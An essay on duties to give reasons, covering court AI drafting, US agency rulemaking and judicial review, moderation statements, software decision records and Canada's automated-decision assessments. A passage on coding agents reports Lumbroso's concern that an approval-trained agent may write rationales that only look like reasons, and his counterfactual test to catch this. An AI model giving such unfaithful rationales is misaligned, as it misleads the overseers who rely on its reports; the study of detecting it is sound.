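A court in Shenzhen, China, has begun using AI to draft judges' reasons. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2024) describes a process in which the judge makes an initial decision, a language model generates reasoning to support it, and the judge revises the text. Liu and Li argue that this may amplify errors by reinforcing what the judge already believed, although their experiment with real judges produced mixed evidence.

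The attraction for a busy court is obvious. According to the court, judges in Shenzhen handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 50% more than the year before (Zheng, 2026). That is about three cases every working day. Zheng also reports that dozens more Chinese cities will adopt the AI system. A manager with a similar workload could choose an AI agent and then ask a chatbot to fill in the box marked "Reason". The text would probably be more polished than the five words a doctor types, but the manager would have skipped the thinking that seems to have helped Liu's judges.

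## Agencies and platforms that the law obliges to give reasons

Judges who read a US federal agency's reasons for a regulation can cancel the regulation. The doctors and police officers gave their reasons to people who might think less of them or punish them but could not undo their decisions.

### How American law makes an agency explain a rule

The *Administrative Procedure Act* of 1946, reproduced by the National Archives, sets out the basic procedure for making rules. An agency publishes a notice of the rule it proposes and the law that authorises it, and anyone may comment. After considering the comments, the agency publishes the final rule with a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before it takes effect. An agency with good cause can skip the notice and comments, but it must publish its reasons for doing so.

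People harmed by an agency's rule can often challenge it in court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), judges can check whether the agency had legal authority to act, followed the procedure, and made a reasonable and adequately explained decision. The Administrative Procedure Act requires them to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious".

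Agencies face a stricter duty to give reasons than other parts of government. Chen and Libgober (2023), in *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, point out that Congress doesn't have to explain its laws, and that an appeal court won't reverse a correct ruling just because the lower court gave the wrong reasons for it. Under the Chenery principle, named after a 1940s Supreme Court dispute, a court considers only the reasons an agency gave when it acted, so the agency can lose even if somebody later thinks of an excellent reason for its rule. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes this principle as the one issue on which all the justices could apparently agree in a recent case about banking regulation.

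The Chenery principle requires an agency to have its reasons ready before it acts, so it can't invent them after it is sued. But officials can still choose a policy first and look for reasons in the months before they publish it.

### The missing sentence about airbags

The standard example of judicial review is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983), usually called State Farm. In 1977 the Department of Transportation had ordered carmakers to phase in "passive restraints", which protect people who don't buckle up. Carmakers could choose between airbags and automatic seatbelts, which are attached to the door and close around the passenger. The department's road-safety agency, NHTSA, estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

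NHTSA had expected airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 carmakers were planning to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, and people could easily detach most of those belts and leave them off. The agency concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might save few lives, so it withdrew the rule. State Farm, an insurance company, was among those that sued.

The agency's reasoning sounds sensible, but it left out an obvious alternative. If people were going to detach the belts, NHTSA could have required airbags, which it still believed were effective. Its published explanation didn't discuss this option. In court, lawyers defending the withdrawal offered reasons for rejecting an airbag requirement, such as difficulties with small cars and a hostile public. All nine justices refused to consider those reasons because they came from the lawyers and not the agency.

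The Court's test is still in use. A decision is normally arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to count as a difference of opinion. There must be a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made".

Judges can disagree about whether an explanation passes the test. Five justices also rejected NHTSA's explanation about detachable belts. They thought the agency had overlooked inertia, since someone who reattaches an automatic belt once is protected on every later trip until they detach it again. The other four considered the same explanation adequate, though "by no means a model".

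The Court told NHTSA to reconsider its decision but did not order it to restore the rule. A later Department of Justice brief shows that the rule returned and that carmakers could still choose between automatic belts and airbags. So the agency had to consider requiring airbags alone, but it didn't adopt that option. The Court's ruling may have contributed to the rule's return. But officials had imposed, changed and withdrawn the requirement over about 60 official notices by 1983, and they might have changed their minds again without a lawsuit.

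### A reason the Court called contrived

Under *State Farm*, courts test whether the stated reasons are good enough. Judges rarely ask whether they are the real ones, but the Supreme Court did in 2019, in *Department of Commerce v. New York*. Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, had decided to ask every household about citizenship in the 2020 census. His only stated reason was that the Department of Justice had requested the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

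*The Supreme Court Temporarily Blocks Citizenship Question on the 2020 Census* (Schwartz and Hayes, 2019) summarises the evidence against this account. Ross began taking steps towards a citizenship question about a week after taking office, and showed no sign of interest in the Voting Rights Act. The Department of Justice made the request only after Ross's own department had worked hard to obtain it.

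Five justices, including Chief Justice Roberts, held that the evidence Ross had could reasonably support adding the question. But a different five, again including Roberts, held that the decision was unlawful because the stated reason wasn't the actual one. "Accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise," Roberts wrote, according to The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold* (2019). Ross could try again with an honest explanation, but the government had told the courts that it needed to finalise the form by the end of June. Five days after the ruling, it announced that the census would not include the question.

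Justice Thomas objected that this was the first time the Court had struck down an agency's decision because the stated reason was a pretext. He argued that an adequate stated reason is enough to uphold a decision, even if officials had other, unstated reasons. If the Court had caught only one pretext since 1946, either agencies hardly ever invent reasons or courts hardly ever find out, and the second seems at least as likely. Judges normally take the stated reason at face value. Nobody could have detected the pretext in this case from Ross's memo alone, and the judges relied partly on documents outside the official record, which the plaintiffs had obtained through the lawsuit.

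### Whether the duty slows agencies down

A powerful reader also gives people a motive to write too much. *Regulatory History and Judicial Review* (Phillips and Moffa, 2026) describes a rule on share buybacks issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The final document had 30 pages of changes to regulations and forms, and 179 pages justifying them and answering comments. An appeal court still held that the SEC had failed to respond properly to comments and to analyse costs and benefits.

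In the studies that Phillips and Moffa review, courts rejected roughly a third to a half of the agency decisions they examined. Opponents choose which rules to challenge, so this rate doesn't show how often agencies explain their rules badly overall. An agency can't know in advance which omission a court will object to, so it tries to include everything. Since the 1970s, the average rule has grown from about two pages to ten in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

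In earlier research, Moffa found no significant relationship between the length of an agency's explanation and the rule's chances of surviving in court, so the extra pages don't seem to help there. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because agencies presumably write the longest explanations for the rules they most expect to have to defend. Long explanations can also help people other than judges. Kevin Stack argues that they tell the public what a rule means and how the agency will apply it.

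Critics say that the burden has "ossified" rulemaking, so that agencies make fewer rules and take longer to make them. Thomas McGarity made this argument in 1992, writing that agencies usually hire numerous consultants and spend at least one person-year of staff time on the economic analysis of an important rule. Jason and Susan Yackee argued in 2010 that such worries are more theoretical than real, and later tested them against the volume and speed of federal rulemaking from 1950 to 1990. Richard Pierce replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*. The dispute is hard to settle partly because nobody can count the rules that agencies never attempted.

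The government contracts that Stiglitz studied offer a cleaner comparison, although they are not regulations. The 1946 Act exempts contracts from its duty to give reasons, so Congress could later impose it on some contracts and not others. The new duty did not change the legal standard for awarding a contract without competition. In the draft's preferred estimates, the share of large contracts that officials put out to competition rose by 31 to 35 percentage points more than the share of small ones. The number of large contracts fell by about 54% relative to the number of small ones.

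That 54% probably overstates how much activity the duty prevented, because some parties deliberately kept contracts below the $20 million threshold. Each contract trimmed to $19.9 million counts as one fewer large contract and one more small one. Officials could also avoid the paperwork by holding a competition, just as doctors could avoid the text box by not prescribing. A regulator has to write an explanation whatever it decides, so the duty doesn't favour one choice in the same way.

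It's even less clear whether judicial review improves the rules themselves. Studies of reason-giving in real decisions are so rare that supporters of review mostly have to rely on examples such as the airbags, and critics can cite the share buybacks in response.

Phillips and Moffa would keep the review but shorten the public explanation by letting agencies use internal memos and emails to prove what they had considered at the time. This would spare agencies some defensive writing. The census case suggests that internal documents can reveal more than the official statement, but officials who know that a judge may read their emails will probably write them with the judge in mind.

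Courts may become more demanding. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that judges should no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of the law. Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, warns that judges could now also review agencies' policy choices too strictly, though they are still supposed to be highly deferential to those choices.

### Reasons compared with calculations

Since 1981, presidents of both parties have also required American agencies, by executive order, to justify major rules with a cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a rule's expected costs and benefits, in money where possible. The White House's budget office reviews the analysis. Critics say officials can manipulate the figures or use them to disguise a decision made on other grounds. Cass Sunstein, who once ran the office that does these reviews, argues that the method protects officials from predictable errors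 of reasoning. Chen and Libgober checked 422 publications that cite Sunstein's article on this and found none that had tested the claim.

They tested it themselves, alongside ordinary reason-giving, in three online experiments with about 7,800 people matched to the American adult population. Each experiment targeted a different bias:

- In the partisan experiment, people decided whether to support a highway bill. They learned either that their own party backed it or that the other party did.
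- In the framing experiment, they chose between a safe and a risky programme against a disease. The description counted either the lives saved or the deaths, although the outcomes were identical. People usually gamble more when they read about deaths.
- In the scope experiment, they decided whether to expand a crop insurance scheme that would create either 500 jobs or 2,500. People often give much the same answer whatever the number.

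Before choosing, some participants had to explain their attitude to the options in a few sentences, with no rules about what they wrote. Some had to do a simple cost-benefit calculation, some did both, and some did neither. For the highway bill, those doing the calculation stated how much shortening a trip by 30 minutes was worth to them, multiplied this by 10 billion, and subtracted the project's $15 billion cost. Someone who valued the saved time at $2 would get a net benefit of $5 billion. Participants could ignore the result when choosing.

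Chen and Libgober measured the effect of each procedure with this equation:

support = β₀ + β₁ × cue + β₂ × procedure + β₃ × cue × procedure + error

In the highway experiment, "cue" is 1 if the participant's own party backed the bill and 0 if the other party did. β₁ is the extra support from the party label when people skip the procedure, and β₃ is how much the procedure changes that extra support. If a calculation only raised everyone's support for highways equally, it would affect β₂ and leave β₃ at zero.

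The table shows how many percentage points each cue added to support for the policy, or to the choice of the risky programme. A smaller number means less bias for the first two cues, but a larger number is better for the third, because people ought to care about 2,000 extra jobs. The two approximate figures are calculated from averages in the article.

| Cue | Neither procedure | Reasons only | Calculation only | Both |
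| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own party backs the bill | 30.4 | ≈29 | 18.1 | 19.8 |
| Deaths mentioned instead of lives saved | 26.8 | 30.5 | 24.8 | 12.9 |
| 2,500 jobs instead of 500 | −5.0 | 5.9 | ≈1 | 10.8 |

Writing reasons had almost no effect on partisanship. The calculation reduced the effect of the party label by about 11 points on average, and writing reasons as well did not reduce it further. Writing reasons helped more in the jobs experiment, where it made people about 10 points more responsive to the number of jobs, a borderline statistically significant result. Adding the calculation may have helped a little more, but that could easily be chance.

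Framing was the only bias that required both procedures. Each had little effect alone, but together they halved the bias. The evidence that the combination achieved more than the separate effects would suggest is borderline, so this result needs repeating.

Chen and Libgober suggest that people explaining a partisan choice could give a vague but plausible reason, such as that the country needs better roads. The calculation made them think about time and money instead, and it seems to have worked even for people who got the arithmetic wrong. In the jobs experiment, by contrast, only people whose arithmetic was consistent became more responsive to the number of jobs. These comparisons involve small groups, so they are hints at most.

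Two studies that Chen and Libgober cite found opposite effects. In one, asking politicians for justifications made their partisan reasoning worse, perhaps because politicians are good at finding arguments. In the other, participants were much less influenced by party labels when researchers urged them to be even-handed and told them they would have to justify their views. That fits Tetlock's finding that expecting a listener can matter more than the act of writing. Chen and Libgober's own participants filled in an online survey and had little reason to worry about who would read what they wrote, so their experiments provide little evidence about reasons written for a court or a boss.

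The participants were also ordinary citizens doing a much simpler exercise than any agency does. Real regulators are experts, often work in groups and have more reason to get the answer right. Chen and Libgober still expect similar results from regulators, because these biases have been hard to remove in experts too, but they say this needs testing. In two of the three surveys, people assigned both procedures were more likely to quit, though including everyone who had made a choice before quitting hardly changed the results.

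A full cost-benefit analysis can cost an agency millions of dollars. Chen and Libgober think most of the improvement might come from its first two steps, listing the effects and counting them, and most of the expense and controversy from putting a price on them. Nobody has tested this, but copying the first two steps would cost little. An organization could ask a manager how many old files an AI agent would delete, how much money that would save, and how many of the files somebody might still need, instead of asking why the agent should delete them.

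### Reasons for every moderation decision

An agency may spend years on one rule, whereas online platforms make millions of decisions about posts and accounts. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain nearly all of these decisions. If a platform removes a post, makes it harder to find or suspends an account, it must send the user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, the law or platform rule that the user broke, any use of automated tools, and the ways to appeal. The main exception is for bulk commercial spam.

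Platforms, except those run by small companies, must also send these statements to a public database run by the European Commission. The database has received billions of them since it opened in September 2023. People could not write individual explanations at that rate. Platforms' software fills in a standard form, choosing most answers from fixed lists, and can reuse the same sentence in the free-text boxes.

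If software produces the text, writing it can't make anyone think harder about a decision. The text can still benefit readers, but the benefit differs between the user and the public. A user who receives a stock sentence about nudity knows which picture it refers to and can contest the decision. Someone searching the database can't judge whether the sentence was accurate, because the entry doesn't include the picture and must not contain personal data.

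Boilerplate is therefore almost inevitable, but it is less of a drawback here than in a doctor's note because standard answers are easy to count. Researchers can compare how often platforms rely on a particular rule or leave decisions to software. Fagan and Geller could show how little "high crime area" meant in New York only because officers had ticked the same boxes on millions of forms.

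## Software teams that record why they chose a design

Programmers often have to change a system after its designers have left. They can see from the code what the system does, but rarely why the designers rejected a simpler approach. Some teams therefore keep a design rationale, a record of the question the designers faced, the options they considered, the arguments for and against each, and their choice. Courts and police supervisors read reasons to check up on the writer, whereas programmers read them to do their own work. Programmers' experience is useful evidence on whether written reasons help later readers, even if writing them doesn't change the original decision.

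### From issue maps to decision records

In 1970 the design theorist Horst Rittel and his colleague Werner Kunz proposed the issue-based information system (IBIS), which records a discussion as it unfolds. An issue is a question, a position is a possible answer, and an argument supports or opposes a position. Suppose a team is discussing what its software should do with files that nobody has opened for a year. One position is to delete them. An engineer argues against this because the legal team sometimes needs old contracts. Somebody then asks how the software could recognise a contract, and that becomes a new issue with its own positions.

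In a later method, questions, options and criteria (QOC), the team lists the options for each question and assesses every option against the same criteria, such as how much it saves and how easily someone could get a file back. IBIS records the course of the argument, while QOC makes it easier to notice that nobody checked whether the team could recover a deleted file.

Neither method caught on. *Software Architecture Design Reasoning* (Tang, Han and Vasa, 2009) reports that such methods failed in practice because the reasons for a design were hard to capture and communicate.

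The format that has spread is much simpler. In 2011 Michael Nygard popularised the architecture decision record, a short document about a single decision. It typically has a title, the context, the decision and its consequences, as *Lore* (2026), a proposal for recording reasons for coding agents, describes it. Many teams also list the alternatives. This is an invented record for the storage example:

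> Title: Archive old files instead of deleting them
>
> Context: Storage costs $4,000 a month, and nobody has opened most of the files in the past year. The legal team sometimes needs old contracts, and our software can't reliably tell a contract from any other file.
>
> Decision: We will move files that nobody has opened for a year to archive storage, which is cheaper but slower.
>
> Alternatives: Deleting the files would save more, but we might lose a contract. Leaving them where they are would cost more every year.
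>
> Consequences: Staff will wait several hours for an old file. We should reconsider deletion if the legal team moves its contracts to a system of its own.

A later reader can tell from the last sentence when to reopen the decision. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) proposes a format that requires such a condition. The writer gives the options, a recommendation, the rationale, a level of confidence, and a "falsifier", which is the evidence or change in circumstances that would change the recommendation.

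### Whether writing down reasons improves the design

The evidence that recording reasons improves designs comes from small experiments, most of which measured how people discussed a design rather than how good it was.

Antony Tang and several colleagues argued in a 2008 paper that explicit reasoning improves the quality of software design. *Improving Software Design Reasoning* (Tang, Bex and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which six of 12 student teams got cards reminding them to reason about their design, and those teams reasoned more. But the researchers warn that designers can write a rationale to fit a decision they have already made instinctively, so asking for a rationale doesn't guarantee any reasoning. *In two minds* describes a similar study of 12 student groups, some of which heard an outsider's reflections on their reasoning. Those groups' discussions improved, but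 only under certain conditions.

In the closest test of the claim, *Evaluating Design Rationale in Architecture* (2019), De Jong, Van Der Werf and colleagues divided ten experienced architects into two groups and prompted one group to record their reasons while they worked. That group produced better designs, but with only ten people, one or two unusually strong architects could account for the difference. Across the experiment, better rationales were also associated with better designs, but a good architect would probably do both well anyway.

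The prompts in these experiments may matter more than the written records. A team that answers "What else could we do?" aloud may benefit as much as one that writes the answer down, but none of these studies compares the two.

### Whether a record helps the people who change the system

There is better evidence that records help later readers, much as written rationales helped other forecasters in the tournament.

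In *Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making*, Falessi, Cantone and Becker (2006) gave 50 master's students in Rome a fictional hospital system whose requirements had changed and whose original designers were no longer available to explain their choices. Each student had to reconsider two design decisions, one with a record of the reasons and one with only the original choice. Every decision appeared with reasons for some students and without them for others, so easier decisions could not favour either condition.

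The records scored how important each goal was to a decision and how well each option met that goal. The reader could then compare the options with a simple sum:

benefit of an option = Σ (importance of a goal × how well the option meets it)

The storage decision shows how this helps when circumstances change. Suppose saving money and recovering files both start with an importance of 3. Then the legal team moves its contracts elsewhere, and the importance of recovering files drops to 1.

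| Option | Saves money | Allows recovery | Benefit at first | Benefit after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete | 5 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Archive | 3 | 5 | 24 | 14 |

An engineer with this record can change one number and see that deleting the files is now slightly better than archiving them. If the team had recorded only its decision to archive, the engineer would have to work out the goals and options again.

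The students first decided alone. They then met in teams of five to agree on all their decisions together.

| Result | With the reasons | Without the reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct decisions, working alone | 86% | 64% |
| Correct decisions, as a team | 67% | 11% |
| Average time, working alone | 11 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Average time, as a team | 17 minutes | 19 minutes |

Both improvements in correctness were statistically significant, while the differences in time were not. The team result makes the improvement look larger than it is because Falessi and colleagues treated a team's five decisions as a single result, which apparently counted as correct only if all five were right. If each decision has a 64% chance of being right, the chance of getting all five right is 0.64⁵, or about 11%. With an 86% chance, it is about 47%. With nine teams in the analysis, the reported team percentages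 correspond to six successful teams with the reasons and one without.

The experiment also favoured the records. The researchers counted the most common choice as correct, and in every case it was the one they thought best. Records that score the options on the researchers' own scheme would naturally lead readers towards that choice. The students had also received 11 hours of training. The result is good evidence that a careful, well-understood record can help, but most teams don't have records like that.

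An earlier experiment by Bratthall, Johansson and Regnell had less consistent results. Seventeen people from industry and universities predicted which parts of two complex embedded systems a change would affect. With a design rationale, they were faster and more accurate on one system, but the results for the other were inconclusive.

Records of design reasons may be worth having only for complicated designs. Tang, Han and Vasa asked nine architects and designers, with an average of almost 17 years in the industry, to explain four parts of a Chinese interbank payment system. The participants first read the original specifications and then a diagram that linked each choice to its reasons. They could explain two of the parts from the specifications alone.

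The architects needed the diagram for the other two parts. One of these sent payment messages without waiting for each reply. The architects had guessed from the specifications that this was for speed, and the diagram confirmed it and showed the consequences. Because replies could arrive late, the designers had needed ways to detect and recover missing messages, and finally a separate alarm service to time them. Some of the architects then suggested a simpler alternative. But all of them had read the specifications first, so part of the improvement could have come from spending longer on the system.

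### Reasons written after the design

Designers often write their records late or not at all. In *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986), David Parnas and Paul Clements argued that a late account can still be useful. Nobody designs software by moving neatly from requirements to finished code, because customers change their minds and designers make mistakes or discover important facts too late. Parnas and Clements recommended writing the documents as if the process had been orderly, much as mathematicians publish a clean proof instead of the muddle that led to it. They also recommended recording rejected alternatives, and they did not want designers to invent their reasons.

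The experiments support the view that readers can benefit from a design rationale even if nobody wrote it while making the decision. Bratthall and colleagues tested a rationale written after the system existed, Tang and colleagues reconstructed the reasons for the payment system afterwards, and Falessi and colleagues wrote records for a made-up project.

These experiments did not test whether a late account gives the real reasons, which sometimes matters. Suppose a team chose a database because it was the only one they knew, but later wrote that it was the fastest. Their successors can test its speed and may find that it is fast, but they won't learn that the original constraint disappeared when the company hired people who knew other databases. The judges who settled on a verdict first could similarly find lawful grounds for it afterwards. A late account is safest when readers can check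 its claims against the system.

Lumbroso, who maintains a widely used tool that frees disk space on machines that run automated software jobs, gives an example of such a check. After a break from the tool, Lumbroso returned and wrote down years of unrecorded decisions. One record explains why the tool should not remove the swap file by default. The computer uses this file when it runs short of memory, and removing it can cause crashes that seem unrelated to the tool. One user needed "a couple of days" to trace a failure to the option that removes it.

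A first draft of the record recommended turning off a second option for the same reason. A collaborator checked the code and found that the option had been off by default since 2022. Lumbroso withdrew the recommendation but left the mistake and its correction in the record. Tidying up the record in the way Parnas and Clements suggest might have removed both, and a later reader could then have made the same mistake.

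### Why teams stop keeping records

Writing a record takes time, and usually somebody else benefits later. During training, the students in Rome took an average of 17 minutes to write a record and 3 minutes to update one after the requirements changed. The records did not save readers any time, so their value lay entirely in better decisions. If someone uses every record once and the improvement is 22 percentage points, each additional correct decision takes about 77 minutes of writing (17 divided by 0.22). If people use only one record in ten, it takes about 13 hours, which is still worth spending on a decision about a hospital's alarm system but not on one about the colour of a button.

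The person who spends those 17 minutes may have left the company before anyone reads what they wrote. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, attribute poor documentation to developers' lack of motivation and effort. Company standards don't seem to solve this. In an earlier survey, Tang and colleagues found that architects didn't record their reasons systematically even where their companies had development standards. Those standards evidently had less force than the antibiotic alert, which interrupted the doctor.

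Records also go out of date. A team that changes its code must also remember to update a separate document, and *Lore* describes decision records as routinely falling behind. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, cite a study of 395 developers in which architecture documentation was mostly incomplete, informal and outdated. An outdated record may be worse than none, because it can lead a newcomer to trust a constraint that no longer exists.

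Falessi, Briand and colleagues conclude in *The value of design rationale information* that complete records take too much effort to write, maintain or read, and suggest recording only what people will need. It is hard to know in advance what that will be. An experience report published by the Agile Alliance, an association for software developers, describes a team in which one member, Michael, at first recorded decisions alone. His colleague Joe saw the point only after the team had to redo large parts of the system and, within a month, "no longer knew which direction was up". The team later learned that not every decision was worth recording. Joe benefited quickly because the design was changing quickly, so the team itself soon needed the records.

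*Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) cites an analysis of projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, which found that use of decision records was low but steadily rising. Researchers are trying to make the records less work to write. In *One Size Fits All?* (2026), 33 students compared two templates to find out which elements give readers enough information to justify the effort of writing them.

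### Whether AI models can recover the reasons from code

So far, AI models seem better at working out from finished code what a team decided than why. If they could work out the reasons too, teams would have less need to record them.

*Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?* (2026) tests whether four language models can state the design decision behind a commit, which is a saved set of changes to a program. The researchers compared the models' answers with the developers' own documentation. Every model scored above 0.81 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match.

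Despite those scores, the researchers found a serious weakness when they read the answers, because many described the change but not the reason for it. In one project, the developers had decided to move a slow calculation out of a frequently repeated step, but the model listed the pieces of code involved instead. About two thirds of the answers were also two to ten times as long as the developers' versions.

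Older techniques do fairly well if people have left some written record. One called RecovAr searches the code's history and issue trackers, where developers discuss problems. In tests on two open-source projects, it found 75% of the design decisions, and 77% of what it reported was correct. These figures cover decisions rather than the reasons for them, and a search can't find reasons that nobody wrote down.

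A model can also generate reasons instead of looking for them. Zhou and colleagues asked five models to produce a rationale for 100 decisions taken from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and from GitHub. Generating reasons is a good way to find arguments a team has overlooked. But a sound argument for a database doesn't show that anyone had it in mind when choosing it. If a company used a model to fill in its missing records, the reasons would be written after the decisions, by a model that had no part in making them.

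### Records that coding agents read

A coding agent starts each session with no memory of the project, so the reasons for a design are now needed the same day, not just several years later. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026), which gives advice on research software, therefore recommends keeping a log of decisions and calls it the most valuable and the rarest document for work with agents.

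Most developers give agents rules instead of reasons. They write the rules in context files, such as AGENTS.md, which the agent loads at the start of a session. Ghimire and Damian cite a census of 22,854 popular projects on GitHub, about a quarter of which had instructions for agents. The developers gave no reason for 74% of the directives.

The missing reasons matter most when a rule conflicts with the code. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others. The code already violated 33 of them (18%) when the developers wrote them, and it continued to violate nearly all of those. Many of these rules apparently describe the design a team wants rather than the one it has. An agent that reads "Do not import 'moment'" but finds that component throughout the program gets contradictory signals. In one of Ghimire and Damian's illustrations, the developer explains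 the contradiction by adding "we are replacing it".

There is little evidence on whether explaining an instruction's purpose changes what an agent does, because most studies compare agents that have a whole context file with agents that have none. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) summarises an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, in which agents completed slightly more tasks with files written by developers and slightly fewer with files written by a language model. The files raised costs by about 20%. Agents used the tools named in a file far more often than other tools, so the files clearly affected what they did. Another study cited in the paper found that a file reduced the time agents took. In a third, the most helpful rules were prohibitions, such as not rewriting unrelated code. These results suggest that agents respond to instructions, but they can't show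 whether adding a purpose to an instruction helps.

*Lore* proposes recording the reasons in the commit message, the note that a developer attaches to each change. Nobody can alter the message later, and it stays with the change it explains. But the reason can become outdated. An agent that finds a five-year-old message about a slow network can't tell from the message whether the network is still slow.

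### Records that coding agents write

If an agent writes the record, the developer has almost no extra work, but the record gives much less assurance that anyone thought about the decision. Lumbroso describes giving an agent the five-part format and broad freedom to start a software project. Within an afternoon the agent had written the code and six decision records, each with an open question for Lumbroso. Answering one of these questions later led the agent to find and fix a bug. Lumbroso presents this as an illustration, since nobody tried the same project without the records.

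Lumbroso also expects that an agent trained to win approval will fill the rationale box with text that only looks like a rationale. To detect this, Lumbroso proposes a test. First, someone who has seen only the record predicts whether the agent would choose differently if a particular fact changed. Then the same model repeats the task without seeing the record, once with the original facts and once with that fact changed. If the predictions keep failing, the choice may not have depended on the stated reason, but the record may also have left out relevant context, or the model may be inconsistent.

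Lumbroso's worked example is about how a mobile app should keep users logged in. The recommended option lets the app check a temporary pass without contacting a central server each time. According to the record, this choice should change if a security review requires that the company can cancel a login immediately. A reader would therefore predict a different choice after such a review, but not after a change to the app's colours.

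The first published version of that example based the decision on how often users would have to log in again. But the recommended option and one of its rivals both allowed seven days between logins, so the stated reason could not explain the choice between them. A supervisor who checked only that a reason had been given could easily have approved it.

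## Government departments that must say why they automate

Canada's federal government requires departments to give reasons before they hand decisions to machines. Before a department uses software to help decide who gets a work permit, for example, it has to publish a completed questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which has a section headed "Reasons for automation". A department does this once for each system, whereas a company might want a reason for each task that a manager gives an AI agent. But both concern the choice to delegate to a machine, and some of the departments' answers are public.

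The obligation comes from the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, a central agency, issues for other departments. The assistant deputy minister in charge of a programme, or another official the department names, must complete the assessment and release the final results before the system goes into use. The directive covers any software that makes an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client, even if it only follows fixed rules. It doesn't cover systems that a department is still testing.

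According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a team should fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch. The department should publish the second version on the Open Government Portal. The team therefore first states its reasons early enough to influence the design, but outsiders usually see only the later version.

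### What departments have to explain

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the latest wording. A team starts by ticking its reasons for automating. The choices are reducing a backlog, improving the quality of decisions, lowering costs, doing work that people couldn't do in a reasonable time, using "innovative approaches", and "other".

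The team then describes its clients' needs and how it identified them, the benefits it expects, how it will confine the system to those needs, and any trade-offs between clients' interests and the programme's objectives. It gives its performance targets, how well it meets them now, and how it expects the system to change that. It also says whether it considered non-automated alternatives and, if so, why it preferred automation. Finally, it ticks boxes for what would happen without the system, such as the service being slow, costing too much or not existing.

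A department has to explain why it should act at all, why it should use a machine, and what the system should achieve, which is much better than filling in a single box marked "Reason".

The questionnaire still has gaps. The reason "Use innovative approaches" would justify automating anything. A team that never considered an alternative can tick "No" and explain nothing further, so the follow-up question applies only to teams that considered one.

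### Why Canada added the questions

The directive took effect in April 2019, but at first it didn't require departments to justify using AI. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, found no mechanism for giving clients or the public such a justification. Departments had to describe the project and name general motives such as lower costs, but they didn't have to show that automation was necessary to meet a particular need. Around 80% of federal institutions were exploring AI in 2019–20, with over 300 projects at various stages. Bitar and colleagues, who worked on AI policy at the Treasury Board Secretariat, thought that some departments were drawn to automation because it was popular and had no clear need for it.

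Bitar and colleagues decided against a separate rule requiring departments to prove the need for automation, because general criteria would be hard to define and apply consistently. They proposed adding questions for project leaders to think about and answer in public. The proposal was kept in a Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2023) consultation, and the questions were in use by September that year, when the immigration department's assessment of its work-permit tools appeared on the Open Government Portal. The directive now also requires departments to publish assessments before launch. Bitar and colleagues had found that departments published some only after the system was running.

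The draft had a useful question that would have required departments to explain why they expected the system to be as effective as they claimed. The version they used in 2023 left it out, and in the published assessments they only had to tick "slightly", "moderately" or "very" effective. The 2025 version has a space for an explanation. Its separate questions about current and expected performance are probably the bigger improvement, because someone can later check whether the prediction came true.

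### Three departments answer the same questions

Three published assessments, all from before the 2025 changes, show what departments write:

- Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) covers two tools that sort work-permit applications from people already in Canada. The tools can declare a routine applicant eligible but can't refuse anyone, and an officer makes the final decision. They use rules written by staff, not AI.
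- Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning model for unemployment benefits. The model predicts which claims would pay a different amount if officers recalculated them, so that the department can close the rest.
- Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers an AI assistant that looks up information for staff who are working through a backlog of federal employees' pay problems.

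The table summarises their answers.

| Question | Work permits | Unemployment benefits | Pay problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What trade-offs did you consider? | Faster processing against proper checks | None | Speed, accuracy and quality all matter |
| Why did you prefer automation? | An analysis of strengths and weaknesses favoured it | It would reduce the backlog | Staff can't keep up, and looking things up takes too long |
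| How effective will the system be? | Very | Very | Very |

The pay department gave the most specific explanation of why it preferred automation. It said that an employee processing one deduction might have "multiple screens to navigate through" and then need to find the relevant directive. It had consulted these employees, who said that looking up information by hand was a main barrier to clearing the backlog. It reported that the assistant had so far cut the time spent on one type of case by an average of 22%. A reader can understand from this what the assistant is for and can ask whether the reduction lasted.

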